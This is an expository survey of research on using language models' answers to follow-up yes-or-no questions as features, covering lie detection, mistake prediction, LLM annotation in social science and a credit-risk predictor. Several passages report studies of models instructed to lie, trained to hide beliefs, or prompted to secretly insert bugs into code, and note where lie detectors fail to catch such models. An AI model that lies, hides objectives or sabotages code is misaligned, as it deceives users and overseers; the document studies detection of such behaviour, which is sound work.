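The published weights are easy to read but hard to interpret. In the detector built from questions about lying, a yes to "Is the previous statement accurate?" counts as evidence of honesty, as expected, but so does a yes to "Is the previous statement false?" A yes still counts as evidence of honesty when the question adds a reminder that the model is under oath, but when it adds a threat of torture, a no does. Because 24 related questions contribute to the prediction together, readers can infer little about how liars behave from a single weight.

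The name "lie detector" is not quite accurate, because the detector's output closely followed how often the model would go on to lie in later answers, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.96. It could give a false alarm when GPT-3.5 had been told to lie but hadn't yet answered anything. Two other prompts made GPT-3.5 lie once and then mostly tell the truth. For these lies, the average predicted probability of lying was zero with factual questions, 0.33 with ambiguous questions and 0.55 with questions about lying. The ambiguous questions and those about lying had therefore picked up something besides a tendency to keep lying.

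Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested the method on newer models in *Did you lie?*, training a new detector for each. When a prompt told the models to lie about trivia, the detectors' median balanced accuracy was 0.81. (This is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.) The researchers then trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman. On these, the median balanced accuracy was 0.50 and the AUC was 0.62. The method also failed when a prompt alone told a model to hide its belief about the user's gender, so the kind of lie seems to matter, as well as whether it comes from a prompt or from training. A user could not have predicted this failure by reading the questions.

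### Predicting mistakes from follow-up questions

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, applied the idea to ordinary mistakes. Their method is called QueRE. Sam and Finzi, in *Eliciting Black-Box Representations from LLMs through Self-Queries*, had presented an early version at a workshop. If x is the original question and a is the model's answer, each follow-up question qⱼ produces one soft answer,

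zⱼ = P(yes | x, a, qⱼ).

There are about 50 follow-up questions. The researchers wrote a few themselves, such as "Are you sure?", and GPT-4 wrote 40 more. A logistic regression uses the features to predict whether the model's answer was correct. It also receives the model's confidence before and after answering and, on tasks with a fixed set of options, the probability of each option, so its predictions don't depend only on the follow-up questions.

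The table compares QueRE's AUC with that of the best other method on a selection of tasks.

| Task | Model | QueRE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.56 (variety among sampled answers) |
| School mathematics | GPT-4o-mini | 0.73 | 0.55 (variety among sampled answers) |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | LLaMA3-70B | 0.95 | 0.80 (confidence after answering) |
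| Natural Questions (search queries) | GPT-4o-mini | 0.68 | 0.70 (agreement among sampled answers) |
| WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles) | LLaMA3-8B | 0.53 | 0.60 (full output probabilities) |
| DHate (hate speech) | LLaMA3-70B | 0.79 | 1.00 (internal values) |

QueRE clearly leads in mathematics and programming. On Natural Questions, its AUC was about 0.95 for all three LLaMA models but only 0.68 for both GPT models, and for those two, comparing several sampled answers worked slightly better. On hate speech, a predictor with access to LLaMA3-70B's internal values produced a perfect ranking, and QueRE did far worse.

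When a company doesn't reveal the probabilities behind a reply, a developer can ask each question k times and use the share of yes replies instead. Sam and colleagues prove that, with n training examples, the error in the weights shrinks at the rate 1/√n + √n/k, so k must grow faster than √n for the error to vanish. In their experiment with GPT-3.5 on HaluEval, a test of made-up answers, sampling reduced QueRE's AUC by less than 0.02, but that AUC was only 0.59 to begin with.

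The same features can be used to detect how a model has been set up. GPT models were given different system prompts, which are instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Some were helpful, while others told the model to be harmful or to answer incorrectly. A linear classifier could tell the two kinds apart with 87% accuracy for GPT-3.5 and 93% for GPT-4o-mini. When the harmful prompt told the model to secretly insert bugs into code, accuracy was 99% and 100%, respectively. A harmless prompt asking for caution barely changed the features, and a classifier could detect it with only 54% accuracy, so the method doesn't react to every change of prompt.

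QueRE could also distinguish LLaMA models of different sizes almost perfectly, and it picked out GPT-4o-mini from three other models with an AUC of 0.998. A customer could use it to check whether a company is supplying the model it charges for. QueRE also separated copies of the same LLaMA model stored at 16-bit and 32-bit precision, with AUCs of 0.99 for the 3B model and 0.97 for the 8B model. Rounding a model's numbers seems unlikely to change whether it understands emotions or verifies its sources, so the classifier most likely tells the copies apart by tiny, consistent shifts in probability that have little to do with the content of the questions.

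### Replacing the questions with unrelated sentences

Sam and colleagues tested how much the follow-up questions matter by replacing them with unrelated sentences. GPT-4 wrote ten of these, including one that begins "Rain pattered gently on the window". The feature was still the probability of "yes" as the reply, although the sentences were not questions. On three sets of questions put to LLaMA3-8B, the follow-up questions generally gave better predictions, but the unrelated sentences also produced useful features.

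This is possible because the probability of the next word depends on everything earlier in the conversation, including the original question and answer. The next-word probability after any fixed sentence is therefore a measurement of the model's internal state. With enough of these measurements, a regression can find a combination that correlates with mistakes, much as random combinations of an image network's internal values classified photographs about as well as named concepts did.

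Many of QueRE's real questions may work in the same way. Only a handful of the 40 that GPT-4 wrote are about the answer at hand. Others, such as "Can you create images?" and "Do you use encryption to secure data?", should get the same reply whatever the model has just said. Suppose the soft answer to "Can you create images?" averages 0.10 after correct answers and 0.13 after wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each group. The hard answer is always no, but if the soft answers follow a normal distribution, their AUC is

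Φ(0.03 / (0.01 × √2)) ≈ 0.98,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The final model would give this question a large weight, and a reader might invent a story about why models that think they can draw make more mistakes.

The better results with real questions are some evidence that the wording matters. "Do you think your answer is correct?" is clearly about the outcome, and on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, that question alone had an AUC of 0.92 for the smallest LLaMA model, compared with 0.96 for QueRE. But any yes-or-no question also makes "yes" and "no" likely replies, which may make their probabilities more informative whatever the subject. Pacchiardi and colleagues' nonsense questions are a better control for this than statements about rain, because they are at least phrased as questions. Sam and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for a more varied list of follow-up questions,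 but this didn't reliably improve the predictions, possibly because questions that look different to people don't always draw different information from the model.

This is consistent with what Sam and colleagues say about their method. They treat the features as "abstract inputs to a predictive model", not as explanations, and write that interpretability was not their aim. Someone who presented the questions and weights as an explanation of why a model makes mistakes would be making a claim that Sam and colleagues avoid.

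A detector can work as long as the replies differ between right and wrong answers, or between lies and honest statements, whereas an explanation has to identify that difference correctly. Detection may be enough for a customer who wants to catch a substituted model. But when conditions change, a user who doesn't know why a detector works can't tell in advance where it will stop working. The failure on Qwen models with secrets is an example.

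### Questions about an outside text

The wording may matter more when a language model answers questions about a clinical note or a story. Language models get many of these questions right, which they could not do if the wording were irrelevant. Recording only the model's answer, and not its probability, also discards most of the small shifts in probability that QueRE can use.

Political scientists have also changed the questions in this setting, and they found a different weakness. They ask language models to sort texts using a codebook, which gives each category a label and a definition. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) proposed swapping the definitions among the labels to see whether the model follows the label or the definition. After a swap, the label "rally" might have the definition of a march, so a model that follows the codebook should label marches "rally". Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026)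 ran a large version of this test on Mistral-7B in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*.

| Texts | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Chose another label |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests (8 categories) | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% |
| Violence in Pakistan (12 categories) | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% |
| Party platforms (49 categories) | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |

The remaining replies were not valid labels. For the protests, the model followed the new definition less often than the 12.5% expected from picking a category at random. So the wording strongly affected the answers, but mainly through the familiar label rather than the definition. A swapped codebook is an unusual input, and the many replies that fit neither reading suggest that it also confused the model. Still, developers who attach special definitions to their questions may face the same problem. If clinicians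 define "high-risk surgery" by an expected blood loss, the model may go by the ordinary meaning of the phrase instead.

Further training didn't make models more faithful to the written definitions. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on human labels, which improved their accuracy with the normal codebook. But after a swap, the fine-tuned models kept the original label 5 to 29 percentage points more often. They followed the new definition reliably more often in only one of six comparisons, by two points.

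Examples in the prompt can also change what a question means in practice. Adding similar texts with their human labels improved accuracy, but on the two tasks where it helped most, copying the most common label among those texts gave 74% to 93% of the improvement. Changing the labels on the examples also shifted the model's answers. If the developer's prompt contained examples, a published list of questions is incomplete without them, because readers can't see how the examples shaped the answers.

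### Testing a question list

These experiments suggest a test for any question list. A developer can reword the questions, replace them with unrelated text, and change the answering model, comparing the answers and predictions after each change.

A language model's answers often change when a question is reworded, even if the meaning stays the same. When Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B whether it had a "hidden objective", it answered yes, but when they asked about a "secret objective", it answered no. Its answers were the same after other researchers had trained it to have such an objective. The newer Qwen models made far fewer false confessions in a related test, so part of the problem may be the model's age.

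Answers to questions about outside material can be just as unstable. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) put nine versions of a question about the ordinary meaning of words to 15 models, using 138 scenarios. The model's judgment was the same under all nine versions in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, though a single differing answer was enough to fail this test. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) reversed the order of the entries in a detailed codebook for political events without changing any words, and 21.2% of the answers changed. The same codebook had raised the models' average F1 from 0.457 to 0.633, so it helped them predict the right label even though their answers depended on something irrelevant.

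Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't show developers whether its answers depend on the wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports that models choosing genes from experimental data gave very stable answers when a prompt was repeated but different answers to similar prompts. According to *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), answers to subjective questions are also less stable than answers to objective ones, which is another reason to ask whether a note mentions a fall rather than whether the patient seems frail.

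At least one of the new wordings should reverse the question. If the model answers the content, then

P(yes | question) + P(yes | reversed question) ≈ 1.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) tested this with questions about whether an action would be wise. Four of 16 models usually said no to both the original and the reversed questions, with yes rates of 15–20% and mostly 9–26% respectively, so their two rates added up to less than half of what they should have. Rewording without a reversal did less harm. Rankings of the models by how closely their answers followed the benefits of acting had correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 between different wordings.

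The developer should keep the weights fixed when testing new wordings. Cooney and colleagues also built a detector that reads a model's internal values as it answers "did you lie?" When they asked about honesty or truthfulness instead, the detector's median balanced accuracy fell only from 0.82 to 0.79. But they retrained the detector for each wording, so the result shows that the useful information remained, not that the answers stayed the same.

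Replacing the questions requires the opposite approach, because old weights make no sense for new inputs. The developer puts in the same number of unrelated sentences or nonsense questions, keeps the answers soft or hard as before, and refits the final model. If A₁ is the AUC with the real questions and A₀ the AUC with the replacements, a simple measure is

(A₀ − 0.5) / (A₁ − 0.5).

With A₁ = 0.80 and A₀ = 0.74, this is 0.8, so the unrelated text gives four fifths of the predictor's advantage over guessing. When the value is high, good predictions are no evidence that the answers reflect the content of the questions. The real answers may still be correct, since accurate answers and meaningless readings may both predict the outcome. Only checking the answers can show whether they are. For the complaint letters, hard answers to nonsense questions would probably be nearly constant and predict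 nothing, but soft answers might still vary with the customer's mood.

Another competent answering model should give much the same answers to a clear question, so the old weights should still work reasonably well. QueRE does fairly well on this test, with weights fitted to LLaMA3-8B giving an AUC of 0.83 on LLaMA3-70B, compared with 0.89 for weights fitted to the larger model. But Pacchiardi and colleagues' nonsense questions also transferred between models, so success means little unless the replacements do much worse.

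When a model is asked about its own answers, a developer can also test whether its replies depend on self-knowledge by giving a second model the original question and answer and asking it the same follow-up questions. If the second model's replies predict mistakes equally well, the information was in the answer and not in anything that only the first model could know. There is some evidence that a separate model can predict mistakes well. In *Pinocchio* (2026), a small separate model predicted whether answers were correct with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for the confidence that the answering models expressed.

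## Human annotators and language models compared as sources of features

Social scientists were running regressions on human annotators' answers to fixed questions long before language models existed. A team might hire students to mark thousands of sentences from party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, then test whether the marks differ between parties. Readers call such a regression interpretable, although nobody can inspect how a student decided on each mark. Defenders of question-based predictors can use this to answer the objection that a language model's answers are opaque. They can argue that if a regression on human-coded variables is interpretable even though the coders are opaque, a regression on model-coded variables should be too.

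The reply is partly right. Opacity alone can't disqualify a feature, because that would also rule out much of quantitative social science. But researchers trusted human coders because of precautions, such as written instructions and having several people code the same texts, not because they could see the coders' reasoning. The reply therefore holds only to the extent that those precautions also work for a language model.

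Many researchers have already switched from human annotators to language models. In 2023, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported that ChatGPT annotated texts better than crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 and found that 85 recommended language models for annotation, at least under some conditions, and that 48 of those 85 disregarded validation.

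### Codebooks and agreement

According to *Codebook LLMs*, social scientists almost universally use codebooks to code political texts, and a language model can take the same codebook as its prompt. Human coders usually also train by practising on a few texts and settling their differences. Training improves agreement but also creates unwritten rules, so the published codebook doesn't include everything the coders followed.

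Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, removed this difference. They took 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies, and 13 language models and three people applied identical codebooks to them. The three people were the researchers themselves, all doctoral students, who had no joint training and didn't discuss hard cases. A trained team would probably have agreed more often. The main measure was Krippendorff's α,

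α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. The table leaves Mistral 7B, the oldest and weakest model, out of the second row.

| | Seven studies with higher human agreement | Seven studies with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| α among the three people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| α between people and each model | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
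| Models match one person when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models match one person when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |

Most of the models agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with one another, and both had trouble with the same texts. Experts had trouble with these texts too. The five experts whom Nakamura and colleagues recruited for two of the studies agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed and 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. The 165 crowd workers agreed with the three coders less often than the models did.

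These results are good evidence that much of the disagreement comes from the texts and the codebooks. They are weaker evidence that people and models are interchangeable, because two coders can agree with a third equally often and still make different mistakes. Equivalence is also worth little when nobody agrees. For "emotive rhetoric" in parliamentary speeches, α among the three people was −0.02, so a regression on any one person's answers would be a regression on noise. (A low α doesn't always mean frequent disagreement. For "commercial issues", pairs of coders agreed on 90% of texts but α was only 0.37, because positive texts were so rare that chance alone would have produced about 84% agreement.)

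Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one task, judging whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three human annotators rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models' agreement with them reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Two of the smallest models got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder to apply. The lists in the brain and hospital studies mostly give each question one line, which is very little guidance, so a human team given such a list would probably disagree about many answers too.

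### Tests for replacing a coder

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators, since agreement figures don't show how much agreement is enough. The procedure gives a yes-or-no answer and needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 texts.

1. Leave out one annotator.
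2. For each text, compare the model's answer with those of the remaining annotators, and do the same for the omitted annotator's answer.
3. Calculate ρᶠ, the share of texts on which the model matches the others at least as well as the omitted annotator does, and ρʰ, the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether ρᶠ > ρʰ − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost.
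5. Repeat this for every annotator. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, so a model with ρᶠ = 0.80 could beat an expert with ρʰ = 0.95, given enough texts. A model that passes against experts can therefore be somewhat worse than they are but much cheaper. That trade-off may be sensible for a survey of a million news articles but not for a medical record.

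Calderon and colleagues tested six models of the GPT-4o generation on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some style of prompt. On the dataset most like a question list, which consists of yes-or-no questions about how news articles frame climate change, GPT-4o won against all four human annotators, while Mistral won against only one. Results also varied between questions about the same material, so a developer would have to test each question separately. On photographs of skin lesions, for example, every model tested passed on colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

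Newer models still often fail as substitutes for human annotators. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) draw three human labels for each item and replace one with the model's. The model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best of up to five prompting methods, they passed in 95, though trying several methods also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. No model passed on a dataset about loneliness, although people agreed on it almost perfectly (α = 0.90). Replacing one label in three with the best model's lowered α to 0.61.

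Both tests use other people as the standard, so neither would reveal a bias that people and the model share. One of the datasets, a set of photographs in ten classes, has independent correct labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person there, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is reassuring about easy photographs. (BC-LLM's comparison with human-annotated bird features measured only the final predictions, so it couldn't settle whether the model should replace the annotators.)

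### Asking a coder for reasons

A supervisor can ask an annotator why she marked a sentence as right-wing. Her explanation may be a rationalisation, but the conversation can show that the codebook is unclear. She may also have stopped to ask before marking the sentence. Language models rarely stop to ask, as with the Claude models that read heart patients' records. A model will explain its answer on request, but the explanation can be wrong even when the answer is right, as with GPT-4 and the medical notes.

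Models are much easier to experiment on than human coders, an advantage that defenders seldom mention. A researcher can apply the removal test used on image classifiers to a text, deleting each sentence in turn and checking whether the model's answer changes. A person asked to do the same would remember her earlier answers and lose patience. The test shows what the answer depends on, whereas an explanation from a coder or a model may not. Being able to question a coder is therefore worth less than it seems, provided that developers run such experiments on their models.

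Using several models can also flag some of the problems that a human coder would raise. Nakamura and colleagues suggest having several models apply the codebook and sending the texts they label differently to people, who decide whether each text is ambiguous or the instructions need another rule.

### Errors that repeat

If three coders each get 10% of texts wrong, independently, their majority answer is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Asking one model three times does not reduce the error rate if it makes the same mistakes each time.

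Using different models helps only somewhat, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on a collection of benchmarks. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that erred at random would agree a third of the time. The rate was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models.

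*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found the same problem with yes-or-no questions. Four models answered questions about ten features of 300 writing systems. All four were wrong on 172 items, so a majority vote would have recorded the wrong answer for those items. If each model had been wrong on a fifth of the questions independently, all four would have been wrong on only about five.

Human coders aren't fully independent either. They read the same codebook and often attend the same university, and their identities and beliefs affect what they call offensive. Their labels can also leak, as happened with the bottleneck trained on human labels of celebrity photographs. But a team can hire coders with different views so that some of their quirks cancel out, whereas a single model applies the same quirks to every text.

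*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) shows how large those quirks can be. Three small open models labelled tweets as hateful or not. Mistral missed only 5% of the hateful tweets but flagged 60% of the harmless ones. Zephyr missed 32% and flagged 24%. The true share of hateful tweets was 43%, and Zephyr's estimate was also 43%, because its two kinds of error happened to cancel. A researcher who checked only that total would have thought Zephyr was very accurate. Switching to Mistral would have raised the estimate to 75% for the same tweets. None of the four prompts Kotte tried fixed the problem across the models. These models have only 7 billion parameters and are well behind current ones, so the error rates are out of date, but the cancellation could happen with any model.

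Repeated errors don't always change a conclusion. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a study that used a language model as one of two annotators. In fifty judgements, the model never used two of the five labels. When the researchers replaced it with a person, chance-corrected agreement between the annotators rose from 0.42 to 0.54. The main result, eleven corrected answers against none in the control group, stayed the same.

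### Repeatability, versions and cost

A language model gives clearly more repeatable answers than people do, as long as its version really is fixed and its settings are chosen to give the most probable answer. Under those conditions, it will answer the same question about the same text almost identically each time, which people don't.

Commercial models change often. Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *No Big Deal*, counted four new versions of ChatGPT in about eight months. This is a problem for journals such as *Political Analysis*, whose *Replication guidelines* (2025) require researchers to publish their data and code and to show that others can reproduce the results. A team can archive the model's answers so that others can rerun the regression, but nobody can get new answers from a model that its owner has withdrawn. *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* points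 out that the problem isn't new, since using a commercial model is much like using licensed software, which many economists already do. Human annotation has a similar limit, because researchers can't reassemble a team of student coders from decades ago.

A research team knows when its coders leave, whereas a company can change the model behind a name without telling its customers. This may not matter much for a finished study, but it matters for a predictor in daily use, because the weights were fitted to the old version's answers and the new version may answer yes more often. The developer can avoid this risk by storing and using a copy of an open model. On Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, the larger open models did about as well as the best commercial ones, so the loss of accuracy may be small.

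Language models are far cheaper than human annotators. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors* (Yu and Zhao, 2026) puts the price of the largest models at more than $20 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At $20, asking one question about each of 100,000 texts of 300 tokens costs $600. A person who needed 30 seconds per text would take 833 hours.

Because a language model's answers are cheap, a researcher can also easily try ten versions of a question and keep the most convenient one. Baumann and colleagues note that someone could manipulate human coding in the same way, by choosing coders or rewording instructions, but that this is too expensive to be practical on a large scale.

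### Two kinds of error at 90% accuracy

The effect of wrong answers on a regression depends on what the errors correlate with. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 texts, half truly have some feature. An outcome follows 70% of the texts with the feature and 40% of those without it, so the true slope is 0.30. An annotator, human or machine, gets a random 10% of the answers wrong.

The 500 texts marked yes then consist of 450 that have the feature and 50 that don't, and 67% of them lead to the outcome. Among the 500 marked no, the figure is 43%. The estimated slope is 0.24, or 0.8 of the true value. In general, when half of the texts have the feature and a share e of the answers is wrong at random,

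estimated slope = (1 − 2e) × true slope.

Random errors do more damage when the feature is rare. If only 10% of texts have it, half of the yes answers are mistakes, and the slope shrinks to 0.49 of its true value. (The brain predictor was partly protected because it combined answers from many snippets.)

In the second example, the feature has nothing to do with the outcome, but the annotator's mistakes do.

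| | Positive outcome | Negative outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 500 | 500 |
| Texts that have the feature | 250 | 250 |
| Texts marked yes | 300 | 200 |

If the annotator wrongly marks 50 texts as yes in the first group and 50 as no in the second, 90% of the answers are still correct. But 60% of the texts marked yes have a positive outcome, compared with 40% of those marked no, so the regression gives a slope of 0.2 when the true slope is zero. These answers leak in the stricter sense used for the image classifiers, because their errors carry information about the outcome.

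More data makes this worse. With 100 texts, a slope of 0.2 is about two standard errors from zero, which is barely significant. With 1,000 texts it is more than six standard errors from zero, and with the 100,000 texts that a model can code for $600, it is more than 60.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can bias a regression in this way, citing a proof in Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), *Large Language Models*. In the balanced case above, an error rate of 5% could create a slope of about 0.1, as large as many effects that social scientists study.

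Human coders can make outcome-dependent errors too. Researchers guard against them by hiding the outcome and, where possible, the author's identity from coders. They can withhold the same facts from a model, but a model trained on much of the internet may still link a famous speech to the person who gave it and to what happened next.

### How often the conclusions change

Baumann and colleagues measured the effect on real data, using 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets and 13 million answers from 18 models, with five to seven prompts for each task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, first with the human labels and again with each set of model answers. They counted a conclusion from the model answers as wrong if it differed in significance or direction from the one based on human labels. They call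 such errors "LLM hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result. LLM hacking also includes honest mistakes.

| Source of the answers | False effects | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
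| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The rate of false effects is their share of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference. The rates of missed and reversed effects are their shares of the remaining hypotheses. The overall risk is half the sum of the three rates.

The 31% risk may be lower with current models, since the best ones in the study belong to the GPT-4o generation. Results close to the usual significance threshold (p = 0.05) easily gain or lose significance, and the rate of false effects there approached 70%. A second team of human coders would have changed some of those conclusions too. Baumann and colleagues compared the models with random labels and random errors, not with a second team, so their figures don't show how much worse a model is than another group of people. The reply that "people are opaque too" depends on that comparison.

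Conclusions were often wrong even when the human labels gave a very clear result. For several tasks, models did worse than annotators would have done with the same F1 score but purely random errors, which suggests that the models' errors are systematic. High accuracy gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. When identifying relevant tweets, the models reached an F1 of 0.96 but still had a risk of 16%.

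The risk also had no clear relation to how well human annotators agreed. This seems to conflict with Nakamura and colleagues, who found that models and people struggle with the same texts, but the findings can both be true. Baumann and colleagues had removed the texts on which annotators disagreed, which would have removed most of the errors due to ambiguity and left mistakes that only the models made. Together, the findings mean that high agreement among people doesn't make it safe to have a model answer a question.

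A researcher who deliberately chose among the models and prompts could easily have produced a significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed, hidden 98% of the real effects and reversed 68% of them. Using only the seven best models lowered the rate of false effects to about 70% and the rate of hidden effects to about 68%. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their model and prompt in advance and report everything they tried. Developers who rewrite their questions until the final model predicts well face a milder version of this problem, even if they don't intend to deceive anyone.

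### Correcting the estimate with a human sample

Researchers can repair the estimate without making the model more accurate. They choose some of the texts at random, have people code them, and use the differences between the human and model answers to correct the result for all the texts. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their version design-based supervised learning. It replaces each answer with

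corrected answer = Âᵢ + (Rᵢ / π)(Aᵢ − Âᵢ),

where Âᵢ is the model's answer for text i, Aᵢ is the human answer, Rᵢ is 1 if people coded the text and 0 if they didn't, and π is the probability of choosing a text for human coding. Because Rᵢ/π is 1 on average, the corrected answers have the same expected average as human answers to all the texts would have, however bad the model is. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in the same year, rests on the same idea.

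Suppose the second example is part of a set of 10,000 texts, half with each outcome, and people code a random 1,000. The model codes 60% of the texts with a positive outcome as yes. In the human sample, people code 50% of such texts as yes, so the correction is −10 points. For texts with a negative outcome, the model's figure is 40% and the correction is +10 points. Both corrected figures are 50%, so the false effect disappears.

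The model's answers still make the estimate more precise. With an unlimited number of them, the 1,000 human answers in this example give an estimate about as precise as 2,800 human answers would alone. If the model were wrong on a quarter of the texts, equally often in each direction, this simple correction would be no more precise than using the human answers alone.

Egami and colleagues tested their method on 18 tasks and found little bias, with confidence intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, mixing human and model answers without a correction gave false effects in 30% to 38% of cases. Corrections brought that rate down to around the intended 5% but could raise the rate of missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human answers and no model gave an overall risk of about 20%, which was lower on average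 than any method that used a model. A social scientist who has one hypothesis and can afford 1,000 human answers may not need a language model.

The 2023 method covers regressions in which the model's answers are the outcome. A question-based predictor uses the answers as inputs, which Egami and colleagues treat as a separate problem. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) summarises their later framework, which covers predicted variables more generally.

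All such corrections assume that the human answers are right. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined 46 cases where models and human annotators disagreed. The models were wrong in most of them, but the annotators were wrong in a significant share. When some texts have no single right answer, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. If 40 of 100 texts are clearly yes, 45 are clearly no and 15 could be either, the share of yes answers is between 40% and 55%.

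A corrected slope describes how the feature itself relates to the outcome, which is usually what a reader of the question list wants to know. But using it as the weight in the predictor makes forecasts worse. In the first example, the true slope is 0.30, while the best weight for the annotator's faulty answers is 0.24. A developer who wants both good forecasts and an accurate description of the feature has to publish the corrected slope and the predictor's weight.

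The correction also gives no reason to trust any single answer. In the example, nine tenths of the texts keep the model's answer, right or wrong. If people code a text and say yes where the model said no, the corrected answer is 0 + (1 − 0)/0.1 = 10, on a scale where yes is 1. That number makes sense only as part of an average over thousands of texts, and it could not be used to explain to a person why the predictor put her in the wrong group.

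## Credit decisions and the duty to give reasons

A US lender that rejects a loan applicant must tell them the specific reasons. Those reasons must be true of that applicant, so corrections that only fix averages don't help. Butler and colleagues had this duty in mind when they tested their predictor on credit risk. Their test is also the easiest case for a readable list, because ordinary code can answer every question on it.

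### Ten rules for credit risk

The data came from HELOC, a set of credit records that the credit-scoring company FICO released in 2018 for a competition on explainable machine learning. The task is to predict who is at risk of defaulting on a home equity line of credit, a loan secured by a house. The researchers converted each record from a row of numbers into a text description that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, could read. They used 400 records to build the predictor and 100 to test it.

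1. Haiku sees some labelled examples and writes ten yes-or-no features.
2. Haiku answers all ten for every training record, and a logistic regression learns the weights.
3. The program estimates the accuracy by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the weights to four fifths of the training records and testing them on the rest. It also counts how often each feature gets a yes in each class, and removes each feature in turn to see how much accuracy falls.
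4. Haiku sees these results and a sample of the mistakes. It keeps the most useful features and replaces those that made no difference.
5. The new list takes over only if its cross-validation score is higher. Otherwise the program shows Haiku the rejected list, so that it tries something else.

The search runs for 15 rounds, and most of the improvement comes early. It is unclear how much the search changed, because two of the first ten credit features survived according to the paper's text, but seven according to a chart.

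The prompt requires Haiku to write concrete features and forbids any that need subjective judgment. On the credit records, the result was ten numerical thresholds. These six have the largest weights (a "trade" is a credit account, and "revolving burden" is the balance on cards and similar accounts as a percentage of their limits).

| Feature | Size of weight |
|---|---|
| Revolving burden above 40 | 0.652 |
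| Fewer than 15 satisfactory trades | 0.539 |
| Last "illegal trade" 0 to 12 months ago | 0.505 |
| Under 90% "legal trades" | 0.399 |
| First trade under 100 months ago, and at least 3 new trades in the last year | 0.374 |
| At least 2 banks with a high ratio | 0.314 |

The other four have weights between 0.050 and 0.285. The researchers published the weights without their signs or the intercept. The signs are easy to guess, but readers can't calculate an applicant's probability without the intercept.

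The next table gives the percentage of correct predictions on all three of the researchers' tasks, averaged over three ways of splitting the data.

| Method | News topics | Emotions in comments | Credit risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts | 80.0 | 31.3 | 62.3 |
| Haiku's first ten features | 82.7 | 34.7 | 65.3 |
| Ten features after the search | 81.3 | 41.0 | 69.0 |
| Haiku's direct answer | 89.7 | 38.7 | 50.7 |

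Each credit test has only 100 people, so the search's gain of 3.7 points could easily be luck. The lead of 18 points over Haiku's direct answer is too large to be luck. Word counts are a weak competitor here because they treat "41" and "42" as unrelated words.

### When the model forecasts the risk directly

Half of the people in the credit test were at risk, but Haiku flagged 81% of all applicants as at risk when it had to decide directly. It flagged 80% to 84% of those who were at risk and 74% to 86% of those who weren't, so its answer was almost useless for telling the two groups apart. Someone who saw only the accuracy of 50.7% might have concluded that the task was too hard.

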